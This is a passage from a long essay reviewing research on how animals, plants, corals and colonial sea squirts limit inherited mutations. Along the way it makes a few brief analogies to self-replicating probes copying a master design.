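Selection in the germline can also benefit the next generation. Some selection in the ovary seems to favour working mitochondria, which the child will also need, whereas selection in the testis favours stem cells that multiply, whatever the effect on the child.

A child inherits its mitochondrial DNA from its mother. This DNA mutates quickly and does not recombine, so two copies with different faults can't exchange pieces to make one good copy. Harmful mutations should therefore build up over the generations, a process known as Muller's ratchet, but serious ones are less common than this would suggest.

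One possible explanation is that the ovary destroys the worst egg cells. A human female has 7 to 8 million developing egg cells about halfway through gestation but only 1 to 2 million at birth. *The need for high-quality oocyte mitochondria at extreme ploidy dictates mammalian germline* (Colnaghi, Pomiankowski and Lane, 2021) uses a model to compare this explanation with two others.

The model starts with a fertilised egg containing 524,288 copies of mitochondrial DNA. The embryo's cells divide 12 times without copying this DNA, which leaves an average of 128 copies in each cell. Copying then resumes, and 32 of the cells multiply into about 8 million developing egg cells. About 1 million survive, and each returns to roughly half a million copies as it matures.

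One alternative was a bottleneck, in which the number of copies per cell falls even lower. The eggs then differ more by chance in how many mutations they carry, so selection can act on the children. But an egg that starts with fewer copies needs more rounds of copying to rebuild its supply, which adds new errors. In the model, a narrower bottleneck helped only when the mother had a high proportion of mutant copies, around 10 per cent.

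Culling the worst egg cells also had little effect. Serious mitochondrial disease usually appears only when more than 60 per cent of mitochondrial DNA copies are mutant, and Colnaghi and colleagues assumed that egg cells tolerate mutations similarly. Culling then removes the few cells with very many mutations and leaves the many with a moderate number. Culling worked better if every extra mutation did equal harm, but still only when the mother started with many mutant copies.

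The third explanation is that mitochondria move between cells. In mice, developing egg cells form clusters joined by small bridges. About half of each cell's mitochondria move into one cell, where they gather in a structure called the Balbiani body. The other cells then die. In a cluster of eight cells, the future egg ends up with 8 × ½ = 4 times as many mitochondria as before, so it needs two fewer rounds of copying.

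The transfer may also leave faulty mitochondria behind. If a tenth of the mitochondria are mutant and healthy ones are twice as likely to move, mutants make up about 5 per cent of those that arrive. Movement seems to depend partly on the voltage across a mitochondrion's membrane, which indicates how well it is working. A fault in a probe's master design would produce no such signal during storage, because nothing would be running from it.

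Colnaghi and colleagues compared the explanations with human data, in which about 1 in 5,000 people have mitochondrial disease and 1 in 200 carry a detectable level of mutant copies without being ill. Selective transfer fitted these figures well at the mutation rate the team considered most realistic. Bottlenecks and culling fitted well only if the rate was less than half that. If the model is right, many of the egg cells that die are cells that have already handed over their mitochondria, rather than defective eggs. However, estimates of the mutation rate vary widely, and human egg cells probably, but not certainly, form Balbiani bodies in the same way as mouse egg cells.

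Later experiments support selection on mitochondria in the female germline, but not always by this mechanism. In *Purifying selection during maternal inheritance of mammalian mtDNA depends on autophagy*, Papadea and Larsson (2026) bred mice with many random mitochondrial mutations, then altered the number of mitochondrial DNA copies or impaired autophagy, the process by which cells break down their own parts. They conclude that removing harmful mutations depends on both autophagy and the size of the bottleneck. The bottleneck may therefore matter more than Colnaghi and colleagues' model suggests.

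*Trans-generational maintenance of mitochondrial DNA integrity in oocytes during early folliculogenesis* also reports selection in mice, as egg cells develop inside follicles, the groups of cells that surround and support them. *Single-molecule mitochondrial DNA imaging reveals heteroplasmy dynamics shaped by developmental bottlenecks* reports that the mutant share of mitochondrial DNA fell from 53.1 to 48.5 per cent during early egg cell development in fruit flies. The total number of copies per cell more than doubled towards the end of this period, which suggests that healthy copies multiplied faster than mutant ones.

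## How plants limit inherited mutations without an animal-style germline

Each spring, an oak grows flowers on new twigs, from the same cell lineages that make its wood, bark and leaves. A mutation that arises while a branch is growing can therefore end up in an acorn. Most of the evidence suggests that old trees pass on far fewer mutations than this would lead us to expect. One likely reason is that the cells leading to their flowers divide slowly.

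### The growing tip of a shoot

All the above-ground parts of a plant grow from shoot apical meristems, small domes of dividing cells at the tips of the shoots. Burian (2021), in *Does Shoot Apical Meristem Function as the Germline*, describes how a few stem cells at the centre of each dome supply the rest of its cells. *Arabidopsis thaliana*, a small weed widely used in plant genetics, has three or four of these stem cells at the surface of the dome, as does the tomato. When a stem cell divides, one daughter usually stays at the centre and remains a stem cell. The other moves towards the edge and divides several more times before its descendants become part of a leaf, stem or flower. A cell's position determines whether it is a stem cell, so a cell that is pushed away from the centre stops being one, and a neighbour takes its place.

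This arrangement lets a plant grow a great deal while its stem cells divide only occasionally. A single stem cell division can supply 1,024 cells for the body if the daughter cell and its descendants go through ten rounds of division. A tree's stem cells take 40 days or more between divisions, compared with 3 to 12 days in annual plants. A probe could use a similar hierarchy by copying its master once and making all its working copies from that copy.

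In flowering plants the dome has an outer layer of cells (L1), a second layer beneath it (L2) and an inner mass (L3), each with its own stem cells. Cells in the outer two layers usually divide sideways, so their daughters stay in the same layer. L1 forms the plant's skin, L2 forms the eggs, the pollen and the tissue just below the skin, and L3 forms the inner tissues.

Side branches grow from cells that the main tip leaves behind. As a leaf forms, a few cells at its base stop dividing. Weeks later, or years later in some trees, they become an axillary meristem, a new growing tip with its own stem cells, which can produce leaves and further branches. Flowers develop from similar meristems. A mutation in an L2 stem cell can therefore pass from a shoot to its side branch, then to a flower and a seed.

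### The dispute over a plant germline

The usual view is that plants separate their germ cells late, around when they flower. A recent review, *How meristems shape plant architecture in cereals*, still describes plants as forming a new germline from body cells inside the flower. Lanfear (2018), in *Do plants have a segregated germline?*, collected quotations from 42 papers that either took this view or denied that plants have a germline at all. He argued that the evidence for these claims was surprisingly thin.

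Lanfear pointed out that much of the evidence for late separation concerns when germ cells start to look and behave differently from other cells. This happens late in plants, but the germ cells' lineage could have separated from the body's lineages long before. Botanists also knew that flowers can form from almost any tissue and that cells from neighbouring layers sometimes invade L2. Lanfear replied that a plant might set germ cells aside early and replace them when it loses them, as some animals do. Experiments with marked cells were stronger evidence against early separation, because no marked cells in the early embryo went on to form only reproductive tissue. However, those experiments covered only a handful of small, short-lived species and did not rule out separation between the embryo stage and flowering.

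Lanfear thought there was much stronger evidence that plants have what he called a "functional germline" than that they separate their germ cells early. A functional germline is a slowly dividing lineage that produces both body tissue and gametes. If it divides rarely enough, it could offer most of the benefits of a separate germline.

For *Patterns of Stem Cell Divisions Contribute to Plant Longevity* (2016), Burian, Barbier de Reuille and Kuhlemeier destroyed individual stem cells in some growing tips and traced cell lineages to see where new branches came from. The cells that would form a branch stopped dividing early, while their neighbours carried on. Only seven to nine divisions separated the main tip from the axillary meristem, which grows into the branch, however long that branch later became. The number of branches can therefore grow much faster than the number of divisions. If every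 branch forks at each round, ten rounds multiply the number of branches by 1,024 but add only 70 to 90 divisions to the lineage leading to any one tip.

In the other study, Karel Říha's team counted cell divisions indirectly, using *Arabidopsis* plants with a mutation that stopped them repairing their telomeres, the protective ends of chromosomes. The telomeres therefore got shorter each time a cell copied its DNA. According to a Quanta Magazine article on the website of CEITEC (2019), the Czech research institute where Říha works, the team grew some plants under normal light and others with extra hours of light. Those under normal light lived three times as long, but the telomeres they passed on were only about 15 per cent shorter, so the cells leading to their gametes had evidently not divided three times as often. The team also sequenced the offspring of young and old plants, and the results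 supported the idea that older parents need not pass on more mutations.

The same team used a dye that shows up in a cell only after the cell has divided. Most cells in the growing tip lit up soon after the team added the dye, but a few didn't until just after the plant began to flower. Lanfear notes that these cells may have stayed undivided for most of the plant's life. If so, they were a separate lineage during that time, since a cell that doesn't divide can't add cells to the plant's body.

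Estimates for other plants are also low. Burian gives 34 to 50 cell divisions per generation for annuals such as *Arabidopsis* and maize, about 100 for a 50-year-old tree, and 135 for a spruce 76 metres tall. By the usual count, a 30-year-old man's sperm has been through 429 divisions. The tree figures exclude the divisions that form the flower or cone, but their number should be about the same in young and old trees.

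Plant stem cells may have evolved to divide slowly for reasons other than protecting their DNA. In the Quanta article on CEITEC's website, the evolutionary biologist Sarah Otto suggested that a small, slowly dividing growing tip might be the only kind that can stay balanced on top of the rapidly growing tissue below. Fewer copying errors would then be a useful side effect, and we could not assume that selection had made the stem cells divide as slowly as possible.

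### Mutations confined to one layer

A mutation in a growing tip can spread through a whole branch without reaching any seeds if it is in a cell layer that doesn't produce gametes. Goel, Campoy and colleagues (2024), in *The vast majority of somatic mutations in plants are layer-specific*, tested how well the layers stay apart in an apricot tree. They picked fruit from the tips of seven branches and separated the peel, which comes from L1, from the flesh, which comes from L2. They sequenced each sample deeply enough to find mutations that most earlier studies would have missed by mixing the layers.

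The researchers found 205 small mutations in the fruit. Of these, 123 were only in L1, 70 were only in L2, and 12 were in both. Half of the shared mutations came from one branch, where the peel and flesh may not have been completely separated. Almost two-thirds of the mutations confined to one layer were in L1, which does not normally produce gametes.

The layers were so distinct that peel samples from opposite sides of the tree were genetically more similar to each other than peel and flesh from the same branch were. Within each layer, mutations mostly followed the tree's branching. Of the 64 mutations found in more than one branch, 60 were in neighbouring branches that had grown from the same part of the tree.

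It is not clear why L1 had more mutations. As the outer layer, it gets more sunlight, but its mutations did not show the pattern typical of ultraviolet damage. The researchers also found no significant differences in the activity of DNA repair genes between leaf cells from each layer.

Separate cell layers don't limit inherited mutations when a plant reproduces without seeds. A gardener's cutting contains all three layers, so the new plant inherits the mutations in each. All seven branches of the apricot tree, which was grown from a cutting, shared 21 L1 mutations but only one L2 mutation. The 21 L1 mutations were probably already in the cutting.

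### Tracing the ancestry of germ cells

In his 2018 essay, Lanfear proposed a way to find out when a plant's germ cells separate from its body cells. Researchers would sample body tissue and gametes from several branches, then use shared mutations to build a family tree of the cells. If germ cells separate late, gametes from a branch should be most closely related to the leaves on that branch. If they separate before the plant branches, gametes from different branches should be more closely related to each other than to any leaves.

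Guo, Zhang and colleagues ran a test of this kind in *Testing Weismann's Germ Plasm Theory in Arabidopsis* (2026). Natural mutations are scarce in such a small plant, so the researchers made their own. They gave the plants an enzyme that keeps changing letters in an added stretch of DNA as cells divide (Chinese Academy of Sciences, *Cell Lineage Tracing Reveals Early‑Segregated Germline in Plants*, 2026). Each cell inherits its ancestors' changes and adds more. The researchers sequenced this DNA in the parent plants' leaves and in the plants' offspring.

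The researchers found that some germ cells grouped with body cells from their own branch, as the usual view predicts. Other germ cells, from different branches, shared a recent common ancestor. They concluded that this lineage had separated before the branches formed. On this interpretation, a single *Arabidopsis* plant produces some of its gametes from an early germline and some from a late one.

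*Three Is Not Enough* (2026) criticises a different *Arabidopsis* study, by Xia and others, for reading too much into cells' family trees. That study used a similar method and concluded that every branch and organ above the ground starts from exactly three cells, one in each layer. Other methods give much higher numbers. Researchers have estimated about 30 founding cells for the first true leaf of *Arabidopsis* and 100 to 150 for a maize leaf, and microscope films show dozens in L1 alone. *Three Is Not Enough* argues that Xia's team had found stem cells further back in the ancestry. A stem cell at the centre of the growing tip can leave a patch of descendants, dozens of which later found a branch. All the cells in that branch and layer then trace back to one ancestor, although that ancestor was never committed to forming the branch.

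A similar criticism could apply to Guo's study, although the original was not aimed at it. Two germ cells from different branches may share an ancestor in the main growing tip that also produced body cells the researchers did not sample. That ancestor would not have belonged to a reserved lineage. To establish early separation, the researchers would need to show that the lineage produced only germ cells from some point before branching.

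Gametes from different branches might also group together simply because they all come from the L2 cell layer, since Goel and colleagues found that tissue from the same layer is more alike than tissue from the same branch. Lanfear had advised researchers to include body tissue from L2 for this reason. Guo and colleagues have good evidence that the usual view is too simple, but weaker evidence that *Arabidopsis* reserves a lineage for reproduction.

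There is also some evidence of a separate lineage in strawberries, which spread by runners, long stems that put down roots and form new plants. The Quanta article on CEITEC's website reports that a team including the geneticist Laurence Hurst found five mutations in a runner, and that only one of them, the same one each time, reached the new plants. Hurst put the odds of this happening by chance at less than 1 in 1,000 and suggested that the runner contains something like a germline. But that calculation assumes that each new plant inherited its mutations independently. If the plants all grew from the same few stem cells, they could easily share a mutation, whether or not those cells also formed body tissue.

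### Mutations in old trees

The first sequenced genomes of old trees contained surprisingly few mutations. *Low Rate of Somatic Mutations in a Long-Lived Oak Tree* compared two branches of a 234-year-old oak in Switzerland and found very few single-letter changes established in either branch. According to the Quanta article on CEITEC's website, Philippe Reymond's team estimated that the oak's top leaves had gained no more than about three dozen of these changes, a tenth of the number he had expected based on *Arabidopsis*. A Canadian team found that Sitka spruces 200 to 500 years old had a lower mutation rate per year than many animals.

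The count depends heavily on which mutations researchers include. *Somatic selection shapes mutation accumulation in Citrus sinensis* (Beaulieu, Avila de Dios and Seymour, 2026) reports 12,025 mutations in a single orange tree, the 149-year-old Parent Washington Navel in Riverside, California. Earlier studies of citrus trees had reported between 25 and 73. The new study sequenced 28 leaves, two from each of 14 places, with methods that could detect mutations present in only a small share of a leaf's cells. The typical mutation was in about 15 per cent of the cells.

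Many of the 12,025 mutations will never reach a seed. Of these, 4,794 were in just one leaf, where they probably arose as it grew, so they will be lost when it dies. Another 3,660 were in both of a pair of neighbouring leaves and must have come from a growing tip. These were on average 1.9 times as common at the end of a branch as at its base, as we would expect if they build up while the branch grows. Even some of these will be in cell layers L1 or L3, and so are unlikely to reach a seed. The total counts the different mutations across the whole tree, but a seed can inherit only those in the cell lineage that led to its flower.

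#### Time or growth

*Somatic mutation rates scale with time not growth rate* (Satake, Imai and colleagues, 2023) compared fast- and slow-growing tropical trees and found that they gained mutations at about the same yearly rate. If most mutations were copying errors, the fast-growing trees should have gained more each year. The slow-growing trees had more mutations per metre of growth because each metre took them longer.

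The researchers explain this with a model much like the one for animal germlines. Let α be the number of copying errors per division, β the number of mutations from damage per year, and τ the years between divisions, all measured per site in the DNA. Each division then accounts for α + βτ mutations. Since there are 1/τ divisions a year, the yearly rate is

α/τ + β.

They estimated that cells in the slow-growing species took 3.2 times as long to divide. If copying errors caused all the mutations, the slow growers should have had less than a third as many per year. The equal rates suggest that β is much larger than α/τ. Leroy (2023), in *Re-evaluating the driving force behind mutations*, likewise takes the result as evidence that age matters more than the number of divisions.

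This weakens the case for the functional germline, because infrequent cell division prevents few mutations if most come from damage. But other comparisons link mutation rate to growth. In *Branching architecture limits the number of fixed somatic mutations in trees*, Johannes (2025) cites studies in which faster-growing tissues mutate faster, and notes that the long-lived sweet osmanthus has a yearly mutation rate about a hundredth of that in a short-lived willow. Slower cell division could explain such a difference, but so could better protection from damage or better DNA repair.

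Epimutations are accidental gains or losses of methyl groups on DNA, and plants can pass them to their offspring. Growth also seems to affect their rate, as *Accelerated growth increases the somatic epimutation rate in trees* reports. This does not contradict the tropical tree study, because a cell has to restore its methyl groups every time it copies its DNA. We would therefore expect epimutations to follow cell division more closely than mutations do.

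#### How branching limits the variety of mutations

Johannes uses a mathematical model to show that a tree's shape affects how many different mutations its crown contains. In the model, each branch forks in two, and this repeats *D* times. Every growing tip has *m* stem cells, and each side branch grows from one of them, chosen at random. A mutation in one stem cell therefore has a 1/*m* chance of entering any particular side branch, and if it does, every stem cell in that branch carries it.

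The average number of mutations at the end of a branch is

2*G* × *μ* × *T*,

where *G* is the number of base pairs in one set of chromosomes, *μ* is the mutation rate per base pair per year, and *T* is the time in years it took to grow from the base of the tree to the branch's tip. The number of different mutations in the whole crown is

2*G* × *μ* × *T* × *m* × Σ (2ˢ × *w*ₛ × *p*ₛ).

The sum runs over the levels of branching, from the trunk (*s* = 0) to the outermost twigs (*s* = *D*). Level *s* has 2ˢ segments and takes up a share *w*ₛ of the tree's growing time. The chance that a mutation arising at level *s* reaches at least one tip is *p*ₛ = 1 − (1 − 1/*m*)^(*D* − *s* + 1).

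A tree with three stem cells in each growing tip and ten levels of branching would have 1,024 tips. If each tip had 20 mutations on average, the number of different mutations in the crown would depend on when the tree branched. If the tree spent nearly all its time growing a trunk and then branched quickly, the crown would contain only about 59 different mutations, many of them shared by hundreds of tips. If it branched at once and then spent its time lengthening the twigs, the twigs would share almost no mutations, and the crown would contain about 20,480. Real trees fall between these extremes.

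The average tip has 20 mutations in both cases. Branching can make a tree's seeds more alike, but it does not reduce the average number of mutations they inherit. To slow heritable drift along a line of descent, a tree would need a lower mutation rate or a shorter generation.

#### From branch to seedling

Pine trees sometimes grow a witches' broom, a dense clump of short twigs on an otherwise normal tree. Some brooms come from disease and others from a mutation in the growing tip. For *Dwarfism in Pinus taeda originates from independent somatic mutations* (2025), Guner, Shalizi and colleagues collected cones from seven brooms and from the normal branches beside them. The brooms grew on unrelated loblolly pines roughly 40 to 115 years old.

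In four of the seven families from the brooms, 46 to 54 per cent of the seedlings were dwarfs. We would expect this if the mutation was on one chromosome of a pair, so that half the eggs inherited it, and one copy was enough to stunt a seedling. Another family had 24 per cent dwarfs. The other two had none, so their brooms probably came from a pest or disease. Seeds from the normal branches produced no dwarfs.

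The study shows directly that a mutation acquired by one branch of a mature tree can pass to its seedlings. We can't use it to estimate how often this happens, because the researchers chose branches that a mutation seemed to have altered visibly, and most mutations have no such obvious effect.

Some plants seem to suffer from the mutations they accumulate. A stand of quaking aspen can be one plant that has spread by its roots for thousands of years. *Aging in a Long-Lived Clonal Tree* found that aspen clones had lost 8 per cent of their male fertility on average, and that the oldest had less than a quarter of its pollen fertility left. Pollen has only one set of chromosomes, so a harmful mutation has no normal copy to mask it. Slow cell division may delay this decline, but it has not prevented it in aspen.

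### Selection between cell lineages in a plant

In the testes, a mutation can spread by helping a stem cell multiply. Plant stem cells have fewer opportunities to compete, because cell walls hold them in place and each growing tip has only a few of them. *Genetic diversity within a tree and alternative indexes for different evolutionary effects* (Iwasa, Tomimoto and Satake, 2024) describes how a stem cell lineage spreads when a neighbour leaves no successor. The nearest stem cell divides to fill the gap, so the new copy ends up beside the original. A mutant lineage can also spread by founding a side branch, and whole branches can then compete.

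With so few stem cells, chance has a large effect on which mutations a new branch inherits. Beaulieu and colleagues found that mutations present in most of a leaf's cells followed the branching of the orange tree, while rarer ones had a patchier distribution. A rare mutation can disappear when a new branch starts from cells that lack it. The sequencing also missed more of the rare mutations. In a simulation, it detected 69 per cent of mutations present in a tenth of the cells, compared with 79 to 96 per cent of more common ones.

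Earlier searches for selection in plants mostly found little or none, although a few found signs that plants lose harmful mutations as they grow. Beaulieu and colleagues think many of these studies had too few mutations to detect selection, particularly in genes. Using more than 12,000 mutations from the old tree, they found evidence of selection in its protein-coding DNA. They also found evidence of selection among 28,000 mutations in 199 sweet orange plants related by cloning. The single tree tells us more about competition between cells, because the orange trees were also subject to selection by growers, who choose which ones to propagate.

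Goel and colleagues found a shortage of mutations in genes in both layers of the apricot. This does not prove selection, since genes may mutate less often to begin with, partly because they contain fewer of the short repeats that cells tend to miscopy.

If plants do remove harmful mutations as they grow, their seeds may inherit fewer of them. A cell that grows poorly is less likely to give rise to a branch, and a weak branch will probably produce fewer flowers. But this can work only on mutations that affect growth. A mutation that harms only pollen, as in the old aspens, could spread through a healthy shoot and have no effect until the shoot flowers.

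### What plants gain from late separation

The clearest benefit of making gametes from many cell lineages is that a plant can replace lost reproductive organs. If a deer eats every flower on a bush, the bush can still reproduce because other growing tips can produce more. A plant with an early germline could also recover if its body cells could replace lost germ cells, but drawing on many lineages suits an organism that can't flee from grazing animals.

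Late separation may also let a plant pass on useful mutations. Guo and colleagues suggest that *Arabidopsis* could get this benefit from the germ cells that separate late, while those that separate early limit harmful mutations. *Somatic mutations inferred from RNA-seq data highlight the contribution of replication timing* describes the related idea that variation among a plant's own cells helps it adapt, for example by resisting herbivores or herbicides. A branch with a mutation that deters insects would keep more of its leaves and could produce more seeds than other branches. But the seeds would inherit the resistance only if the mutation was in L2. A mutation in L1 might protect the branch just as well but would disappear when the branch died, unless the plant also spread by runners or cuttings.

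Iwasa and colleagues consider benefits that don't depend on any one mutation being useful. Seeds from different branches of a tree differ slightly more than they would if all its gametes carried the same mutations. This variation could help if the seedlings compete with each other, or if a disease spreads easily among plants that are too similar. It could also help selection remove harmful mutations, if several together do more damage than the sum of their separate effects. Some seeds would inherit many of these mutations and die, which would remove many at once.

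Most mutations that have any effect are harmful, and these advantages have to outweigh that harm. Lanfear points out that an early germline could in principle give a plant much of the benefit with less harm, since its leaves and branches could vary while its seeds inherited few mutations. The plant would lose only the chance to pass on useful mutations, and long-lived trees that gain few mutations each year may not have many useful ones.

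## Corals, sponges and colonial animals, and why only some lineages separate early

Some animals, like plants, make their gametes from the same cells that build the body. Sponges, hydroids and planarian flatworms keep stem cells that can produce both body cells and germ cells. *Deferring Development* (Nakanishi and Jacobs, 2020) calls such stem cells pluripotent. They are called archeocytes in sponges, interstitial cells (i-cells) in hydroids and neoblasts in planarians. In the hydroid *Hydractinia*, switching on one gene, *Tfap2*, in an adult's stem cells is enough to turn them into germ cells.

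*Closing the circle of germline and stem cells* describes an experiment in which researchers gave planarians a lethal dose of radiation and then implanted a single neoblast from another strain. Its descendants rebuilt the whole worm, which took on the donor's genotype. The donor strain reproduces only by splitting, so the experiment did not show whether one neoblast can also restore the germ cells.

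In these animals, a mutation in a stem cell can reach both the body and the gametes, while a mutation in a muscle cell is lost when the worm dies. The barrier lies between the stem cells and the specialised cells they produce. But the protected stem cells also have to keep replacing the body's cells, so they may copy their DNA many times before they produce an egg or sperm.

### Looking for a coral's mutations in its offspring

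A coral colony consists of polyps, small tentacled animals that multiply by budding from a single founder. Broken pieces can grow into new colonies, so one clone can spread over hundreds of square metres and live for centuries. Nobody has yet identified stem cells in corals, and *Spatially restricted coral bleaching as an ecological manifestation of within-colony heterogeneity* notes that it is unclear whether corals have distinct germ cells.

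Mutations offer indirect evidence of where coral gametes come from. If corals separated their germ cells in the embryo, mutations that arose later in a branch would never appear in its eggs or sperm. If ordinary body tissue turned into gametes, nearly all of the branch's mutations would appear in them. If the same stem cells supplied both body tissue and gametes, some of the mutations would appear in the gametes and others would not.

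The first detailed study, *Evolutionary origins of germline segregation in Metazoa* (Barfield, Aglyamova and Matz, 2016), supported early separation in the reef-building coral *Orbicella faveolata*. According to a conference abstract on the project, *Do somatic mutations contribute to genetic diversity in long-lived corals*, the researchers sampled two colonies in the Gulf of Mexico that were probably more than 300 years old. They looked for mutations in tissue and gametes from opposite sides of each colony, because the most cell divisions should separate those samples. Some mutations had spread to as much as half of the DNA in a tissue sample, but none appeared in the gametes.

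#### Offspring with one parent

Vasquez Kuntz, Kitchen and colleagues (2022) came to the opposite conclusion in *Inheritance of somatic mutations by animal offspring*. In 2018 they collected eggs from a colony of elkhorn coral, *Acropora palmata*, in Curaçao. Usually only 1 or 2 per cent of eggs start to develop without sperm from another colony, but this time nearly all did. Offspring with a single parent are useful because any new variant they inherit must have come from that parent.

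The researchers took ten samples from the parent colony and one from each of its five nearest neighbours, which all belonged to the same clone. They tested about 19,700 positions in the DNA and found 268 where a minority of the samples differed from the rest. They also tested 41 of the young corals at four months old. Thirty had one parent, and 11 had a father from Florida, whose frozen sperm the team had added to some of the eggs. Of the 268 mutations, 134 were in at least one of the 30 single-parent corals.

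The 50 per cent figure overstates the strength of the evidence. Forty-seven of the 134 were losses, in which two paired chromosomes that had carried different letters at a position now carried the same one. Self-fertilisation, which produced 28 of the 30 corals, has this effect without any mutation. If a colony has an A on one chromosome and a G on the other, a quarter of its self-fertilised young will have two As. Among 28 young, at least one will almost certainly have two As.

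Gains are better evidence because they add a new letter where the two chromosomes used to match. The young corals had inherited 86 gains, about 40 per cent of those in the adults.

Some of the mutations may also have been errors. The team rechecked ten with a second method and confirmed only two. Vasquez Kuntz and colleagues point out that they could not choose the ten at random. They also note that the original test misreads at most 0.5 per cent of positions, while the 268 mutations make up 1.4 per cent. But that comparison is less reassuring if the 0.5 per cent applies to each reading, because the team read every position in 15 samples and so had 15 chances of an error at each one.

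The results for the corals with two parents are weaker still. These corals seemed to have inherited 41 of the mutations, but at another 30 positions they had variants that neither normal inheritance nor the parent's mutations could explain. Vasquez Kuntz and colleagues treat this part of their study as preliminary.

#### Branches and their own sperm

López-Nandam, Albright and colleagues (2023) guarded against errors much better in *Mutations in coral soma and sperm imply lifelong stem cell renewal*. They collected three colonies of *Acropora hyacinthus* in Palau and kept them in a laboratory. About 20 minutes before the colonies spawned, they broke off branches and put each one in its own container, so they knew which sperm came from which branch. They prepared each sample of branch tissue and sperm twice and sequenced the genomes. Accepting only mutations that appeared both times eliminated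 more than 90 per cent of the candidates.

Each branch had between 146 and 351 mutations that the colony's other branches lacked. Across seven pairs of branch and sperm samples, an average of 26 per cent of these mutations were also in the branch's sperm. The true share may be somewhat higher, because the researchers probably missed some mutations that only a few sperm carried.

We would expect this mixture if the same stem cells supply both body and gametes. López-Nandam and colleagues also considered whether a few body cells in each polyp might turn into sperm. If so, mutations common in the tissue should also have been common in the sperm, but the two frequencies were only weakly related. About three-quarters of the mutations shared by tissue and sperm were gains, compared with a quarter of those found only in the tissue. The researchers conclude that the shared mutations arose in stem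 cells and that coral body cells do not pass mutations to sperm.

Vasquez Kuntz and colleagues left open the possibility that body cells revert to stem cells or turn directly into germ cells. Their data do not favour this over the simpler account, because a mutation in a stem cell would also have appeared in both the adults and their offspring. On the wider definition of the germline, the "somatic" mutations that corals inherit are germline mutations that also appear in the body.

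The shared mutations made up 39 per cent of the new mutations in a typical sperm sample. Without them, there would have been 61 new mutations for every 100, so López-Nandam and colleagues calculate that the lack of an early germline raises the number in sperm by about two-thirds. This assumes that a lineage set aside in the embryo would have gained no extra mutations of its own during the same years, but the work on human eggs and sperm gives good reason to think it would have gained some.

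The *Orbicella* result is hard to reconcile with these findings. The discrepancy could reflect a real difference between the species, which belong to distantly related groups of corals, or the limited number of mutations that early studies followed (9 to 170). However, Barfield and colleagues checked that their mutations were not sequencing errors, and according to López-Nandam and colleagues, they were the only earlier team to do so.

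#### How mutations spread through a colony

In *Mosaic Accumulation of Somatic Genetic Variation and Estimates of Age*, Conn, Renton and colleagues (2026) returned to elkhorn coral in Curaçao and sequenced several samples from each of eight colonies. Seven colonies were known to be six to ten years old because conservationists had bred them. The researchers estimated that the eighth was about 80.

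They found no mutation that had spread to every cell in a sample, even in the oldest colony. This raises further doubt about the 268 mutations in the 2022 study, because that study's method mostly detects mutations that have spread through all or nearly all of a sample. The clone in that study may have been much older, so its mutations would have had more time to spread. But some of the apparent mutations may not have been real.

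A coral's mutations also seem to follow its branches much less closely than a tree's do. Conn and colleagues took 28 samples from one large branch and found that the distance between two samples explained only about 7 per cent of the variation in how much they differed genetically. This may be because a new polyp starts with many more stem cells than a plant shoot does, so no single lineage takes over by chance. Or the same stem cell lineages may supply distant parts of the colony.

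Sharing stem cells between body and gametes could help remove harmful mutations. If a mutation in a coral stem cell harms the polyp's tissues, the polyp may die before it spawns, whereas a mutation in a separate germline would not affect the body until the next generation. There is some evidence of such selection. López-Nandam and colleagues estimated that 78 per cent of random changes in protein-coding DNA would alter a protein. The figure was 74 per cent for mutations found only in sperm and 48 per cent for those also found in the branch. However, the study had only 94 mutations in protein-coding DNA, and the difference was not statistically significant.

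Conn and colleagues found a clearer shortage of mutations in protein-coding DNA, which makes up 13 per cent of the elkhorn coral genome but never contained more than 2.7 per cent of a sample's mutations. Selection could explain this, but so could better DNA repair in genes.

### When one colony takes over another's gametes

*Botryllus schlosseri*, the star sea squirt, forms colonies of small animals that share blood vessels. Every week a new set of buds replaces the adults. Germline stem cells travel through the blood and settle in the buds, where they produce the next eggs and sperm.

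When two colonies grow into each other, the tips of their blood vessels touch and may join. Germline stem cells from each colony can then enter the other's buds. *Increased collective migration correlates with germline stem cell competition* describes how one genotype outcompetes the other and becomes the only source of gametes. The winner remains the only source even if the vessels later separate. The same genotypes tend to win repeatedly, and their descendants inherit the ability. Laird, De Tomaso and Weissman (2005), in *Stem Cells Are Units of Natural Selection in a Colonial Ascidian*, reproduced the ranking of winners and losers by transplanting cells, so stem cells are enough for one genotype to replace the other.

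In a breeding experiment described in *Stem Cells and Innate Immunity in Aquatic Invertebrates*, researchers let two colonies that differed in two pigment genes, one *AAbb* and the other *aaBB*, fuse for a few days. They then separated the colonies and mated each with an *aabb* colony. An *AAbb* colony cannot pass on a *B* from its own cells, so any of its offspring with a *B* must have come from its former partner's germ cells. Such foreign offspring kept appearing for 15 weekly generations of buds. In a few cases, all of a colony's offspring were foreign.

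A colony can keep reproducing after its body is destroyed. When two colonies fuse, the immune cells of one sometimes consume the other. *Invertebrate Immunity, Natural Transplantation Immunity, Somatic and Germ Cell Parasitism* reports that the consumed colony's germ cells quite often survive and take over some or all of the other colony's gonads.

*Botryllus* limits the danger by restricting which colonies can fuse. A single gene, *fuhc*, controls whether two colonies fuse. According to *Histocompatibility in Botryllus schlosseri and the origins of adaptive immunity*, they fuse if they share at least one variant of the gene. Otherwise, inflammation blocks the connection. Most populations have more than 300 variants.

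If there are 300 equally common variants and every colony has two different ones, two unrelated colonies will share a variant only about 1.3 per cent of the time. If two parents have four different variants between them, three out of four pairs of their offspring will share at least one. Most fusions should therefore be between relatives. Full siblings share half their genes on average, so a colony that loses its gonads to a sibling still passes on some of its genes indirectly.

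Tissue recognition usually keeps a genotype with aggressive germ cells from invading unrelated colonies. The genotype can still exploit its relatives, because recognition does not stop a takeover once the blood vessels have joined. Probes that accepted copies of each other's master designs would need a similar test, but a test of kinship would not show whether the incoming copy was sound.

### Competition between cells

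*Botryllus* gives some support to the biologist Leo Buss's 1980s explanation of early separation. If any cell lineage in a body can produce gametes, a mutant lineage can gain by producing more than its share, even if the body suffers. Setting the germ cells aside early removes this opportunity. A muscle cell can then pass on its genes only by helping the related cells in the ovary or testis.

Buss thought that plants could do without an early germline because their rigid cell walls stop mutant cells from spreading through the body. Animal cells have no such walls, so his explanation predicts that animals in general separate their germ cells early, but corals, sponges and planarians do not.

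Radzvilavicius, Hadjivasiliou and colleagues (2016), in *Selection for Mitochondrial Quality Drives Evolution of the Germline*, raise a more basic objection. Most bodies grow from a single cell, so their cells start out genetically identical. Suppose a new mutation lets a cell lineage produce 90 times its fair share of a colony's gametes, but halves the fertility of any colony made up entirely of mutant cells. The mutation has this advantage only in the first colony, because each offspring that inherits it grows from one mutant cell and has no normal cells for the mutants to outcompete. It still halves fertility in each later generation, which cancels the 90-fold gain within seven generations.

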